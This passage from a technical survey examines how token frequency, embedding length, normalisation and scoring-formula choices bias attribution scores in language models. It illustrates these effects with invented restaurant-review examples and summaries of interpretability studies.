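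GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, shows the opposite pattern. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports a Spearman correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its embedding's entries. This variance grows with the embedding's length, so rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings in GPT-2 and shorter ones in the LLaMA-style model. An auditor therefore has to check the direction for each model, which requires only the model's embedding table and a list of token frequencies.

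### What length does to a score

How much the effect of word frequency on embeddings changes an attribution score depends on the method. In a model that adds up a contribution from each word, $f = \sum_j w \cdot x_j$ with $w = (3, 4)$, the gradient with respect to every embedding is $w$, so every word has a gradient norm of 5. Gradient times input is $w \cdot x_j$, which triples when the embedding is scaled by three.

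| Word | Embedding | Length | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| soup | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| bisque | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| chowder | (1.6, 2.6) | 3.05 | 5 | 15.2 |
| hotel | (4, −3) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The embeddings of "the", "soup" and "bisque" point in the same direction, so their scores differ only because the embeddings differ in length. "Hotel" has the longest embedding but scores 0, because its embedding is at right angles to $w$. A longer embedding raises the score only if its direction matters to the output.

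In this model, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same scores as gradient times input. So does leave-one-out, because deleting "bisque" removes its contribution of 15, and so do Shapley values if an absent word contributes nothing. Length therefore affects the scores from all of these methods, but it does not affect the gradient norm.

The score of 15 for "bisque" could be a frequency artefact or correctly reflect something the model has learned, depending on which replacement words count as plausible. Replacing "bisque" with a word like "chowder" changes the output by only 0.2, so nearly all of the score reflects the distance from a zero vector that no word has. Replacing it with "soup" lowers the output by 7.5, so the model does respond to the embedding's length.

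Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, complicates this in real models. In the simplest version, $f = w \cdot x / \lVert x \rVert$, the embeddings (1, 0) and (2, 0) both give an output of 3. But the gradient norm is 4 for the first and 2 for the second, because a change of fixed size can rotate a short vector more than a long one. Gradient times input is 0 for both, because making the embedding longer or shorter doesn't change the output.

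Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that this collapse is general. When gradient times input passes backwards through a layer normalisation, the total of the scores is multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about a hundred-thousandth of the total survives. Attention distorts the total too, because nudging an embedding changes both the vector and the weight it receives. The remedy that Ali and colleagues propose is to hold the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor constant while computing the gradient. The calculation then resembles the linear model again, except that normalisation has already evened out the lengths.

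The effect of embedding length therefore depends on where the model applies normalisation. BERT normalises its embeddings before the first attention layer, which removes most differences in length. GPT-2 and Llama normalise the copy that enters each block, but the original embedding also continues along the residual connection. The layers add their outputs to it there, so a longer embedding makes up more of the sum.

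Normalisation also makes gradient norms depend on embedding length, and they tend to be higher for shorter embeddings. If rare tokens have longer embeddings in BERT, as they do in GPT-2, the extra length would lower their gradient norms. But Hollenstein and Beinborn found higher gradient norms for rare words, so embedding length is unlikely to explain their result.

The near-zero embeddings are the extreme case. Liu and colleagues shrank the embedding of a token in the middle of a text and measured its gradient. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest entry of the gradient stayed between 56 and 98, because the first attention layer adds normal-sized vectors from earlier tokens. In xLSTM-7B, which uses gated recurrences instead of attention, the largest entry reached $10^{32}$ for an embedding of length $10^{-30}$. A near-zero token in this model also blocks information from earlier tokens, so its vector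 stays tiny over many layers, and each normalisation can multiply the gradient by up to 1,000.

These were gradients of the training loss, but the gradient of a logit would pass back through the same layers. A gradient norm would then rank the token first in almost any prompt, only because the token never appeared in training. Multiplying by the embedding cancels most of the explosion in the gradient, so gradient times input would have an ordinary size.

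### Attention weights and the vectors they multiply

Normalising embeddings to equal length leaves information about frequency in their directions. Gong and colleagues reported that more than 90 per cent of a rare word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space were also rare, and often unrelated to it in meaning.

Attention can use the frequency information in embeddings. Kamoda and colleagues split the scores behind GPT-2's first-layer attention weights into six terms. One term depends only on which token receives the attention, not on its position or on the token attending to it. This term correlated with token frequency at −0.68 in one attention head and −0.31 in another, so rare tokens get extra attention by default in these heads. The term comes from a constant vector, called a bias, that GPT-2 adds when it computes its queries. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no such biases, so they lack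 this term, though frequency could still affect the others.

In BERT, frequency shows up mainly in a quantity that attention weights leave out. An attention head doesn't add the weighted input vectors themselves. It first transforms each one:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, t(x_j), \qquad t(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$ are learned. Token $j$ adds $a_{ij}\,t(x_j)$ to position $i$. For example, "the" might have a weight of 0.5 and a transformed vector of length 1, while "bisque" has a weight of 0.25 and a transformed vector of length 4. Ranking the tokens by weight alone would put "the" first, even though its contribution has length 0.5 and that of "bisque" has length 1.

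BERT gives common words less influence by shortening the vectors they contribute, which the attention weights alone don't show. This explains the previous section's correlations with frequency rank (1 for the most common word), which were 0.06 for attention weights and 0.75 for the length of the transformed vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* measured both on 992 Wikipedia passages, averaging over all 144 of BERT's attention heads.

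Part of the contrast comes from punctuation and the markers that BERT places at the start of a text and between passages. These are very common and often get high weights, but their transformed vectors are short. For the separating marker, weight and length correlated at −0.69, so a head can give the marker a high weight while taking in almost nothing from it. When markers, full stops and commas were excluded, the correlations with frequency rank were 0.28 for the weights and 0.69 for the lengths. The weights therefore favour rare words a little, but much less than the lengths do.

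Most of the variation in the transformed vectors comes from the learned transformation. The lengths of the input vectors typically varied by 12 per cent around their average, and those of the transformed vectors by 22 per cent. The discount is therefore a property of BERT itself, and an attribution method that includes the transformed vectors will correctly show it. Scores based only on attention weights will be less strongly related to frequency, but that doesn't make them more faithful.

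In a German-to-English translation model, the same researchers used attention to work out which German word corresponded to each English one. In the best layer of a version with eight heads, the error rate was 39 per cent with the weights alone and 26 per cent with the weighted vectors, so the vectors contain useful information that the weights lack. But a large vector can have little effect on the answer, because other vectors may cancel it or later layers may not use it.

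### Low and high layers

The link with frequency also changes from layer to layer. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) ran 1,000 ordinary English sentences through BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet, and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the vectors from each layer. They then scored tokens in 5,000 new sentences by how improbable their vectors were under that layer's distribution. They call the score surprisal, but it measures how unusual a vector is, not how hard the word is to predict from its context.

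In the low layers of all three models, rare tokens had much more unusual vectors than common ones. This relationship weakened in higher layers, though a little of it remained in the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa. The method itself partly makes rare tokens look unusual, because most words in ordinary sentences are common and so determine where the centre of the distribution lies.

It is unknown why the link weakens. Higher layers may have mixed in so much context that the original token matters less. But when Li, Zhu and colleagues plotted RoBERTa's vectors in two dimensions, rare tokens still occupied a separate region in the tenth of its twelve layers, and the separation had not obviously faded. Vectors in the high layers may therefore still encode frequency, even though frequency no longer makes a vector unusual.

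Scores from low layers are therefore the most susceptible to word frequency effects. This fits the contrast Morger and colleagues found between first-layer and last-layer attention.

Using a higher layer can make the scores ambiguous, because the vector at the position of "good" may already contain the information that "not" came before it. An auditor could then not tell from a high score at that position which of the two words the model relied on. Gradient scores at the input embeddings avoid this ambiguity, but the gradients pass back through every layer and can pick up frequency effects from all of them.

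### Gradients in training and gradients at inference

Training and saliency scores use different gradients. During training, the optimiser uses the gradient of the loss to update the embeddings, and these updates accumulate over the whole run. A saliency score is computed at inference, when the model is fixed, and uses the gradient of one output with respect to one token in one prompt.

Jaiswal and colleagues derive an upper limit on the first quantity. For a token $v$ that makes up a share $f_v$ of the training text,

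$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s=1}^{\tau} \lVert \nabla_{e_v} L_s \rVert^2\right] \le \tau\, f_v\, B\,T\,G^2$$

where $e_v$ is the token's embedding, $L_s$ is the loss at step $s$, $\tau$ is the number of steps, $BT$ is the number of tokens per batch, and $G^2$ is a cap on the squared gradient at any step. In their example of 200 billion training tokens, one of the rarest tokens appears about 1,660 times and a very common one about 1.66 billion times.

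They present these figures as numbers of updates, but a batch produces only one update however often the token appears in it. Their batches of 16,384 tokens give about 12 million updates in total, so the common token gets roughly 7,400 times as many updates as the rare one, not a million times.

Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) found the opposite in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*. They trained a small sentiment classifier and found that a token's aggregated gradient fell as its frequency rose. The two results need not conflict, because the two groups add up gradients differently. Jaiswal and colleagues square each gradient before adding, so nothing cancels. Java and colleagues add the gradients first and then take the length of the sum, so gradients in opposite directions cancel. A common token with gradients of 1, −1, 1 and −1 has a total of 4 by the first method and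 0 by the second. A rare token with a single gradient of 1 has a total of 1 by both.

Java and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, but it assumes that gradients are proportional to self-information, which is close to what they want to show.

Neither total is an attribution score or directly predicts one. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the input embeddings of unseen tokens received no gradient during training, yet at inference a token with such an embedding has an ordinary gradient in Llama-3.1-8B and a very large one in xLSTM-7B. Training frequency can affect a saliency score only through the trained weights, so an auditor has to look for the effect in the finished model.

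## Frequency effects built into the scoring formula

Attribution scores can follow word frequency even when the model treats rare and common tokens alike, because some scoring formulas favour rare or surprising words. This can happen when an auditor merges the scores of word pieces, compares whole responses, chooses which number to explain, or averages over replacement words. These effects are arithmetic, so a few invented numbers can show them.

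### Merging the scores of word pieces

Attribution methods score tokens, but auditors usually want scores for words, so the token scores have to be merged. *Inseq* (2023), which describes an attribution software toolkit, calls this step fundamental and says researchers often overlook it. Studies merge the scores differently. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the scores of a word's tokens, *More Than Words* (2021) averages them, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest.

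Suppose the token scores contain no information at all, and every token gets a random number between 0 and 1. The average word scores would then be:

| Pieces in the word | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Rare words tend to be split into more pieces, so taking either the sum or the maximum of the piece scores would rank them higher even if the model didn't rely on them more. *Learning to Explain* uses the maximum to make its evaluation independent of how words are split. This reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because the highest of three random scores is still, on average, higher than a single random score.

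The mean does well here but badly when a method divides a word's effect among its pieces. Suppose "bisque" raises the logit of "No" by 0.6, and the method splits this equally among three pieces, giving 0.2 to each. The sum gives the correct 0.6, while the mean and the maximum both give 0.2. A common word with the same effect but only one piece would get 0.6, so the mean and the maximum would underrate the rare word. *DePass* (2025) notes that scores can spread over a word's pieces in this way, and gives the example of "Catalonia", which the tokeniser splits into "Catal" and "onia".

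Summing therefore suits integrated gradients and Shapley values, whose scores add up to a change in the output. *Explaining News Bias Detection* gives this reason for summing. Gradient norms don't add up to anything meaningful, and because they are never negative, each extra piece can only increase the sum. Noise in signed scores partly cancels. If each piece has an independent random score around zero, the sum over three pieces is typically 1.7 times as far from zero as a single score, and the mean 0.6 times as far, so rankings by absolute value would still depend on the number of pieces.

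A similar choice arises within each token, because gradient times input produces one number for each entry of the embedding, and these must be combined into a single score. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares averaging these numbers with taking their norm. In the linear model from the previous section, "hotel" had a long embedding with no effect on the output. Its two numbers are 12 and −12, which average to 0 but have a norm of 17. The norm for "bisque", which did affect the output, is 11. With the norm, a long embedding can therefore raise a token's score even when the embedding's direction is irrelevant to the output.

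It is unclear how much the merging rule matters in practice. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found the same overall trend with sums and with maxima. But it merged token scores over whole examples in a prompt, not over the pieces of a word, so its result is weak evidence about rare words.

An auditor can avoid merging by removing or replacing all the pieces of a word together, but the number of pieces may still affect the score because it may affect the model. *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT* (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2020) studied a search model that rates a document by adding up one similarity for each token of the query, so a query word with three pieces contributes three terms. Removing all of a word's terms tended to change the ranking of the documents more for words with a high IDF (a correlation of 0.4). The paper notes that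 such words have more pieces, which increases their importance. The extra weight affects the ranking in this model, so a score that reflects it is correct.

### Comparing responses by their rare words

Leave-one-out and Shapley values need a single number for each output, but a chatbot's output is a text. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, get a number by comparing responses. They remove some of the prompt's tokens, let the model respond again, and measure how similar the new response is to the original:

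$$v(S) = \cos\big(\text{TF-IDF}(r(S)),\ \text{TF-IDF}(r(N))\big)$$

Here $r(S)$ is the response when only the tokens in $S$ remain, and $r(N)$ is the response to the full prompt. A token's score is the average similarity over the sampled prompts that contain it, minus the average over those that do not.

The TF-IDF weights apply to the words of the response, not the prompt. A prompt token therefore scores high if removing it changes the rare words in the response. Suppose a model has to summarise the restaurant review in two words, and only "not" and "bisque" can be removed from the prompt. In the invented restaurant corpus, the IDF weights are 3 for "good" and "bad", 6 for "lobster" and 7 for "bisque".

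| Words kept | Response | Similarity with equal weights | Similarity with TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | bad bisque | 1 | 1 |
| only "bisque" | good bisque | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| only "not" | bad lobster | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| neither | good lobster | 0 | 0 |

With only two removable words, the TokenSHAP score equals the Shapley value. If all words have equal weight, "not" and "bisque" both score 0.50. With TF-IDF weights, the same model responses give "not" a score of 0.17 and "bisque" 0.83. The formula then scores "bisque" five times as high as "not", even though removing "not" reverses the verdict and removing "bisque" only changes which food the summary mentions.

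The result also depends on which texts are used to calculate the IDF weights, and the TokenSHAP formula does not specify them. The library mllm_shap uses the sampled responses, so a word counts as rare if few of those responses contain it, however common it is in English. In the example, each of the four words appears in two of the four responses, so they all have the same weight and both scores return to 0.50.

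Later methods mostly compare responses differently. In mllm_shap, TF-IDF is one of four options. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) uses the cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole responses to compare meanings instead of overlapping words. It scores the tools that an AI agent can call, such as a calculator, rather than prompt tokens. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) also compares embeddings, but scores parts of the prompt. These embedding comparisons contain no explicit weight for rare words, although the embedding model could have learned to emphasise them.

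Chance can also distort the scores, because chatbots usually sample their words and so can give different responses to the same prompt. Naudot and colleagues show that Shapley values may then not add up to the total change in the output. Under TF-IDF, a chance switch from "chowder" to "bisque" would also change the scores more than a chance switch between two common words. Storing one response for each subset makes the scores add up again, but they still reflect the random word choices in that response.

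Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. But randomly assigned scores also produced a difference of 0.017, so chance could explain much of TokenSHAP's result. They did not separate common inserted words from rare ones, so the test cannot show whether rare words get high scores when they are irrelevant.

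An auditor can also keep the original response fixed and measure how likely it is under each changed prompt, which avoids comparing responses. *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs*, a tutorial for the widely known attribution library SHAP, does this with the sentence "They love their vodka!" to see which nationality in the preceding sentence makes "vodka" most likely.

### Log-probability and log-odds

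The usual way to express how likely a response is would be its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Another option is to add up their log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the probability $p$ of an output token changes by a small amount $dp$, its log-probability changes by $dp/p$ and its log-odds by $dp/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. The gradients therefore differ by a factor of $1-p$:

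$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The factor is 0.02 for an output token with probability 0.98, and 0.98 for one with probability 0.02. When an auditor adds up log-probability scores over a response, the surprising tokens therefore dominate the total.

Suppose the model answers "No, unpalatable", with a probability of 0.98 for "No" and 0.02 for "unpalatable". In the table, "not" strongly supports "No", and "bisque" weakly supports the unusual adjective "unpalatable".

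| Prompt word | Log-odds score for "No" | Log-odds score for "unpalatable" | Total, log-odds | Total, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.10 |
| bisque | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

For the same model and response, "not" scores five times as high as "bisque" with log-odds, but "bisque" scores almost ten times as high as "not" with log-probabilities.

If the auditor explains only one output token, the factor is the same for every prompt token, so it doesn't change a ranking by gradient norm or by gradient times input. But it can change a ranking by integrated gradients, because the factor varies with the output's probability, which changes along the path from the baseline. This may be one reason Nguyen's rankings depended so much on the target.

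Explaining the probability itself adds a factor of $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. In Rahimi and colleagues' study of spoken stories, the gradient methods explained the next word's logit while erasure explained its probability, so differences between the methods could come partly from their targets. When the next word was split into several tokens, the researchers explained only the first. For a rare word like "bisque", that could mean explaining "bis", which also begins "biscuit".

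Gradient scores also include the factor $1-p$ when they explain the training loss, as in one of the comparisons in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. Averaging these scores over a dataset then gives more weight to inputs for which the model assigned the correct label a low probability. Hollenstein and Beinborn explained logits, so this factor can't account for the correlations they found.

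In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice matters in a related task, finding the training documents behind an answer. They trained a language model with four billion parameters on invented facts, such as rules for sorting objects into two queues, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. The methods they tested compare the gradient of the answer with the gradients of each document's tokens.

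For one query, a document that had taught the relevant rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 with log-probability gradients, and its highest-scoring tokens were mostly names of items. With log-odds gradients, the words that state the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th. The trained model can predict such words with confidence, and when it does, the factor $1-p$ almost removes them from the log-probability score.

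The improvement extended beyond that query. When Yu and colleagues used log-odds and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document, the share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On another dataset, they removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. For one method, accuracy fell by 40 per cent when they ranked documents with log-odds, compared with 8 per cent before the switch, so the log-odds ranking was better at finding documents the model had depended on.

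All these scores are for training documents, not prompt tokens. The factor $1-p$ applies to both, but the experiments don't show that log-odds also gives more faithful scores for prompt tokens.

### Comparing an answer with one alternative

Log-odds compares an output token with all other tokens taken together. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, compare it with a single alternative instead. They explain the difference between the two logits:

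$$z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{alternative}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{answer}}}{p_{\text{alternative}}}$$

Scores that compare the output with an alternative word can be computed with gradient norms, gradient times input or erasure. Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the output. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", that word is "from", which helps explain why a verb ending in "-ing" follows but not why the verb is "barking". Comparing "barking" with "crying" shows that "dog" supports "barking", and comparing it with "walking" shows that "stop" does.

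Explaining the contrast between two outputs, instead of one output alone, can remove some frequency effects. Suppose the full restaurant prompt gives "No" a logit of 8 and "Yes" a logit of 5. Deleting "bisque" lowers both by 2, while deleting "not" lowers "No" to 6 and raises "Yes" to 7. Both words score 2 if the auditor explains only the logit of "No", but "bisque" scores 0 and "not" scores 4 if the auditor explains the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes".

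The contrast removes whatever effect a rare word has on both answers equally. If the word's rarity pushes the model towards "No" in particular, that effect remains. Gradient times input still multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so the embedding's length can affect the score.

Yin and Neubig tested their method on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo with pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason for choosing "themselves" over "herself". Contrastive scores generally picked out such words better than ordinary scores, which were not always better than random scores. Their advantage tended to be larger when the decisive word was farther from the predicted word.

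This is evidence that contrastive scores agree better with grammar, but the models may have relied on other words, and the test did not cover word frequency. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had already developed contrastive explanations for classifiers, where the possible labels supply the alternatives. With an open-ended response, the auditor must choose an alternative, and a different choice can change the ranking.

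### Averaging over plausible replacements

A score that compares a word with plausible alternatives, as the definition of causal reliance does, can still depend on surprisal. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of a response under the real prompt with its average probability when one token could be anything. Here $w$ is the token, $c$ is the rest of the prompt and $r$ is the response:

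$$A = \log_2\frac{P(r \mid w, c)}{P(r \mid c)}, \qquad P(r \mid c) = \sum_{w'} P(r \mid w', c)\,P(w' \mid c)$$

The sum runs over the model's whole vocabulary, including $w$ itself, and gives more weight to tokens that fit the rest of the prompt. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(r \mid w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid r, c)\,P(r \mid c)}{P(w \mid c)}$$

Dividing both sides by $P(r \mid c)$ and taking logarithms gives

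$$A = \log_2\frac{P(w \mid r, c)}{P(w \mid c)} \le -\log_2 P(w \mid c)$$

The inequality holds because $P(w \mid r, c)$ cannot exceed 1. The score is a form of pointwise mutual information, since it measures how much more likely the token becomes once the response is known. The score can't be greater than the token's surprisal given the rest of the prompt, including the words after it.

A token with a probability of 0.9 can therefore score at most 0.15 bits, while a token with a probability of 0.001 can score up to 9.97 bits. The difference matters even when both tokens have exactly the same effect on the model. Suppose the answer "No" has a probability of 0.9 with the original token and 0.3 with any replacement:

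| | Predictable token | Surprising token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the rest of the prompt | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Highest possible score (bits) | 0.15 | 9.97 |
| Average probability of "No" | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Score (bits) | 0.10 | 1.58 |

The surprising token scores about 16 times as high as the predictable one. The predictable token's replacement is the original token 90 per cent of the time, so the average is close to the original probability.

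The score measures how much the token adds to what the rest of the prompt already implies, and a predictable token adds little. Even a sound causal score can therefore correlate with surprisal.

To measure only the effect of changing the word, an auditor can leave the original token out of the average. Both tokens in the example then score 1.58 bits. The same choice affects the measure of causal reliance from the first section. If the original counts as a replacement, the average change in the probability of "No" is 0.06 for the predictable token and 0.60 for the surprising one, but if it is left out, the change is 0.60 for both. However, a token with a probability of 0.9 has only unlikely replacements, so leaving it out makes its score depend on the model's response to unusual prompts.

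Dividing each score by its highest possible value is a poor correction because it would give the predictable token 0.65 and the surprising one 0.16, although their effects are equal.

The limit on a word's score depends on its surprisal given the rest of the prompt, not on its frequency. If "bisque" has a probability of one half given the rest of the prompt, it can score at most 1 bit, even though its self-information in the restaurant corpus is 11 bits. The limit is related to frequency only to the extent that rare words are also hard to guess from the rest of the prompt.

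For words with several pieces, the limit can even keep rare words' scores low. If the tokeniser splits "bisque" into "bis" and "que", each piece is easy to guess from the other. If both have a probability of 0.9, neither can score more than 0.15 bits, however much the model relies on the whole word. Shilpika and colleagues observed lower scores for "Passage", which the models split in two, than for "Question", which they kept whole.

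Replacing single pieces can also produce strings that are not words. For example, the piece "age" in "Passage" got a negative score from a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The model's response discussed "the sentence", and given that response, the model ranked "entence" above "age", which turns "Passage" into "Passentence". When the researchers made this replacement, the model gave a different, more coherent response.

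Shilpika and colleagues calculated the scores for seven prompts and eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Scores near zero were mostly in positions where the model predicted few plausible alternatives, while large scores, both positive and negative, were mostly in positions with many. The limit on positive scores explains why predictable tokens lack large ones, but it doesn't explain the pattern among negative scores, which have no such limit.

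In the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, many tokens were hard to predict but still scored near zero. Shilpika and colleagues take this as a sign of insufficient training, but a near-zero score could also be correct for some words. In the restaurant review, "hotel" is hard to predict because "airport" or "harbour" could easily have appeared instead, but none of these words indicates whether the guest was satisfied.

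## Models that learn to weight rare words

If a model gives rare words more weight, higher attribution scores for rare words are accurate. This is clearest in models that compare or retrieve texts, because a rare word is often the best evidence that two texts are related.

### Sentence encoders before and after training

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a single vector, so software can compare sentences by comparing their vectors. Developers usually start with a general model such as BERT and then train it contrastively, which moves the vectors of similar sentences closer together and those of unrelated sentences further apart.

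Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, tested whether this training makes a model weight informative words more heavily. They used IG to score the words of 3,000 sentences in nine encoders and in the three general models those encoders were built on. The baseline replaced every word with a padding token. Because an encoder outputs a vector, they calculated how much each entry of a word's embedding contributed to each entry of the output, and took the norm of these contributions as the word's score. They then divided each score by the average score in its sentence.

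Next, they fitted a straight line to predict a word's score from its information gain, measured over the other words in the same sentence. They repeated the analysis with SHAP, which replaces words with a mask token and records how the output changes. The table gives the percentage of the variance in scores that information gain accounts for.

| General model and pooling | Encoder after contrastive training | IG, before | IG, after | SHAP, before | SHAP, after |
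|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLS | Unsupervised SimCSE | 0.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| BERT, CLS | Supervised SimCSE | 0.0 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| BERT, CLS | DiffCSE | 0.0 | 31.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| BERT, mean | SBERT | 24.4 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 10.7 |
| RoBERTa, CLS | Unsupervised SimCSE | 2.0 | 29.7 | 1.3 | 11.2 |
| RoBERTa, CLS | Supervised SimCSE | 2.0 | 29.1 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| RoBERTa, CLS | DiffCSE | 2.0 | 28.4 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
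| RoBERTa, mean | SRoBERTa | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| MPNet, mean | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.6 | 21.6 | 0.7 | 30.8 |

Pooling reduces the word vectors to one sentence vector. CLS pooling takes the vector of a marker at the start of the sentence, while mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens.

With IG, the link appears in eight of the nine encoders after training. In "a man is playing guitar", for example, unsupervised SimCSE gives "guitar" a higher score than BERT does, and "is" a lower one. The tokeniser, the baseline and the formula are the same before and after training, so they can't have produced the increase on their own. It has to come from the new weights. (A later section covers a more drastic version of this comparison, which replaces the trained weights with random ones.)

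SBERT is the exception. Information gain already accounted for 24 per cent of the variance in BERT with mean pooling, before any contrastive training, so someone who analysed only the finished SBERT could easily have credited the training with this link. Training did double the slope, from an increase of 0.08 in a word's score per unit of information gain to 0.16, where the average score is 1. The percentage did not rise because the scores also spread out more around the line.

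BERT's starting values of 0 and 24 per cent come from the same trained weights and the same method, and differ only in which output is explained. The choice of output can therefore create or remove most of the link with word frequency, as it did with the log-probability targets in the previous section.

An increase that comes from the weights could still be misleading, because IG might respond to changes in the embeddings that hardly affect the output. SHAP is a useful check because it actually hides words. It confirms the increase for all-mpnet-base-v2 and supervised SimCSE, but shows almost none for the BERT versions of unsupervised SimCSE and DiffCSE. Kurita and colleagues put the SHAP results in an appendix because researchers often consider the method unreliable. Noise would weaken the link, but it is hard to see why it would erase the link in some encoders and leave 31 per cent in another.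 The case for a learned weighting is therefore good for the encoders on which the two methods agree, and weak for the two trained without labelled pairs.

### Why contrastive training favours rare words

Suppose an encoder has to decide whether a second review is a copy of the first or a random one from the restaurant corpus. The first review contains "was", which appears in 512 of the 1,024 reviews. A copy always contains "was" and a random review does half the time, so finding it in the second review doubles the odds that the review is a copy. "Bisque" appears in only eight reviews, so finding it multiplies the odds by 128. The base-2 logarithms of 2 and 128 are 1 and 7, which are the IDF values of the two words. An encoder that weights words by IDF therefore solves this task well.

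Kurita and colleagues give a more formal argument. They assume that the encoder averages the word vectors of each sentence and estimates the probability of a matching pair as $\sigma(s \cdot s')$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the two sentence vectors and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The product $s \cdot s'$ is then the average of $w \cdot w'$ over all pairs of words from the two sentences. Because $\log \sigma$ is a concave function, its value at an average is at least the average of its values:

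$$\log \sigma(s \cdot s') \ge \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{w \in s}\sum_{w' \in s'} \log \sigma(w \cdot w')$$

Skip-gram maximises the right-hand side if the whole sentence counts as a word's neighbourhood. The theorem about embedding length and information gain therefore applies here too, and $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \approx \mathrm{KL}(w)$ at the optimum of this lower bound.

The proof assumes that matching sentences are copies, that the others are random, and that all sentences have the same length. It ignores how words take in context from each other, and it finds the optimum of a lower bound, which may not be the optimum of the real training objective. It also does not cover CLS pooling, which six of the nine encoders use, although these six show some of the largest increases with IG.

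The proof also uses the inner product to compare sentences, whereas real encoders often use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the sentence vector. The relative lengths of the word vectors still matter under cosine similarity, because they affect the direction of the average. If "the" and "bisque" have vectors at right angles with lengths 1 and 3, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with "bisque" and 0.32 with "the".

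The theory predicts a link with information gain in particular. But in the Integrated Gradients results for all nine encoders, self-information explained slightly more of the variance than information gain did (38 per cent versus 32 for unsupervised SimCSE on BERT). The experiments therefore don't show whether the encoders weight words for being informative or simply for being rare.

### Search models and BM25

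BM25 is a formula that search engines have used for decades to rank documents, and it weights rare words openly. For a query $q$ and a document $d$,

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_i \mathrm{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{t_i\,(k+1)}{t_i + k\,(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{d}\,)}$$

where $t_i$ is how often query word $q_i$ occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length and $\bar{d}$ is the average length. The constant $k$ limits the benefit of repetition and $b$ penalises long documents. With $k = 1$ and $b = 0$, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.33 for two and 1.5 for three.

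In the restaurant corpus, a review that contains "bisque" once would get 7 points for it, while one that contains "was" three times would get 1.5. Leave-one-out on the query "was bisque" would give exactly these numbers, and they would be correct because BM25 relies more on the rare word.

Neural search models have no such formula built in, so researchers looked for signs that they learn one. In *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2022), a linear probe predicted a token's IDF from BERT's input embeddings with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.78 for Word2Vec embeddings and 0.04 for random ones. BERT's correlation fell gradually to 0.80 by the last layer, and the drop was smaller in models further trained on search.

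Choi and colleagues point out that IDF can be read from an embedding without the model using it. Their second measurement, of attention, gives more direct evidence of use. In the last layer of ordinary BERT, the correlation between IDF and attention from the start marker to each query token was no higher than 0.08 in any head. After training on search, it reached 0.44 and 0.51 in two heads, while most of the others shifted further towards common tokens.

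ColBERT, the search model from the previous section, matches each query token with the most similar token in the document. Finding the exact word in the document tended to matter more for rarer query words, with a correlation of 0.67 between IDF and the advantage of an exact match. In the query "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", that advantage was 1.62 for "hypertrophy" and 0.11 for "of".

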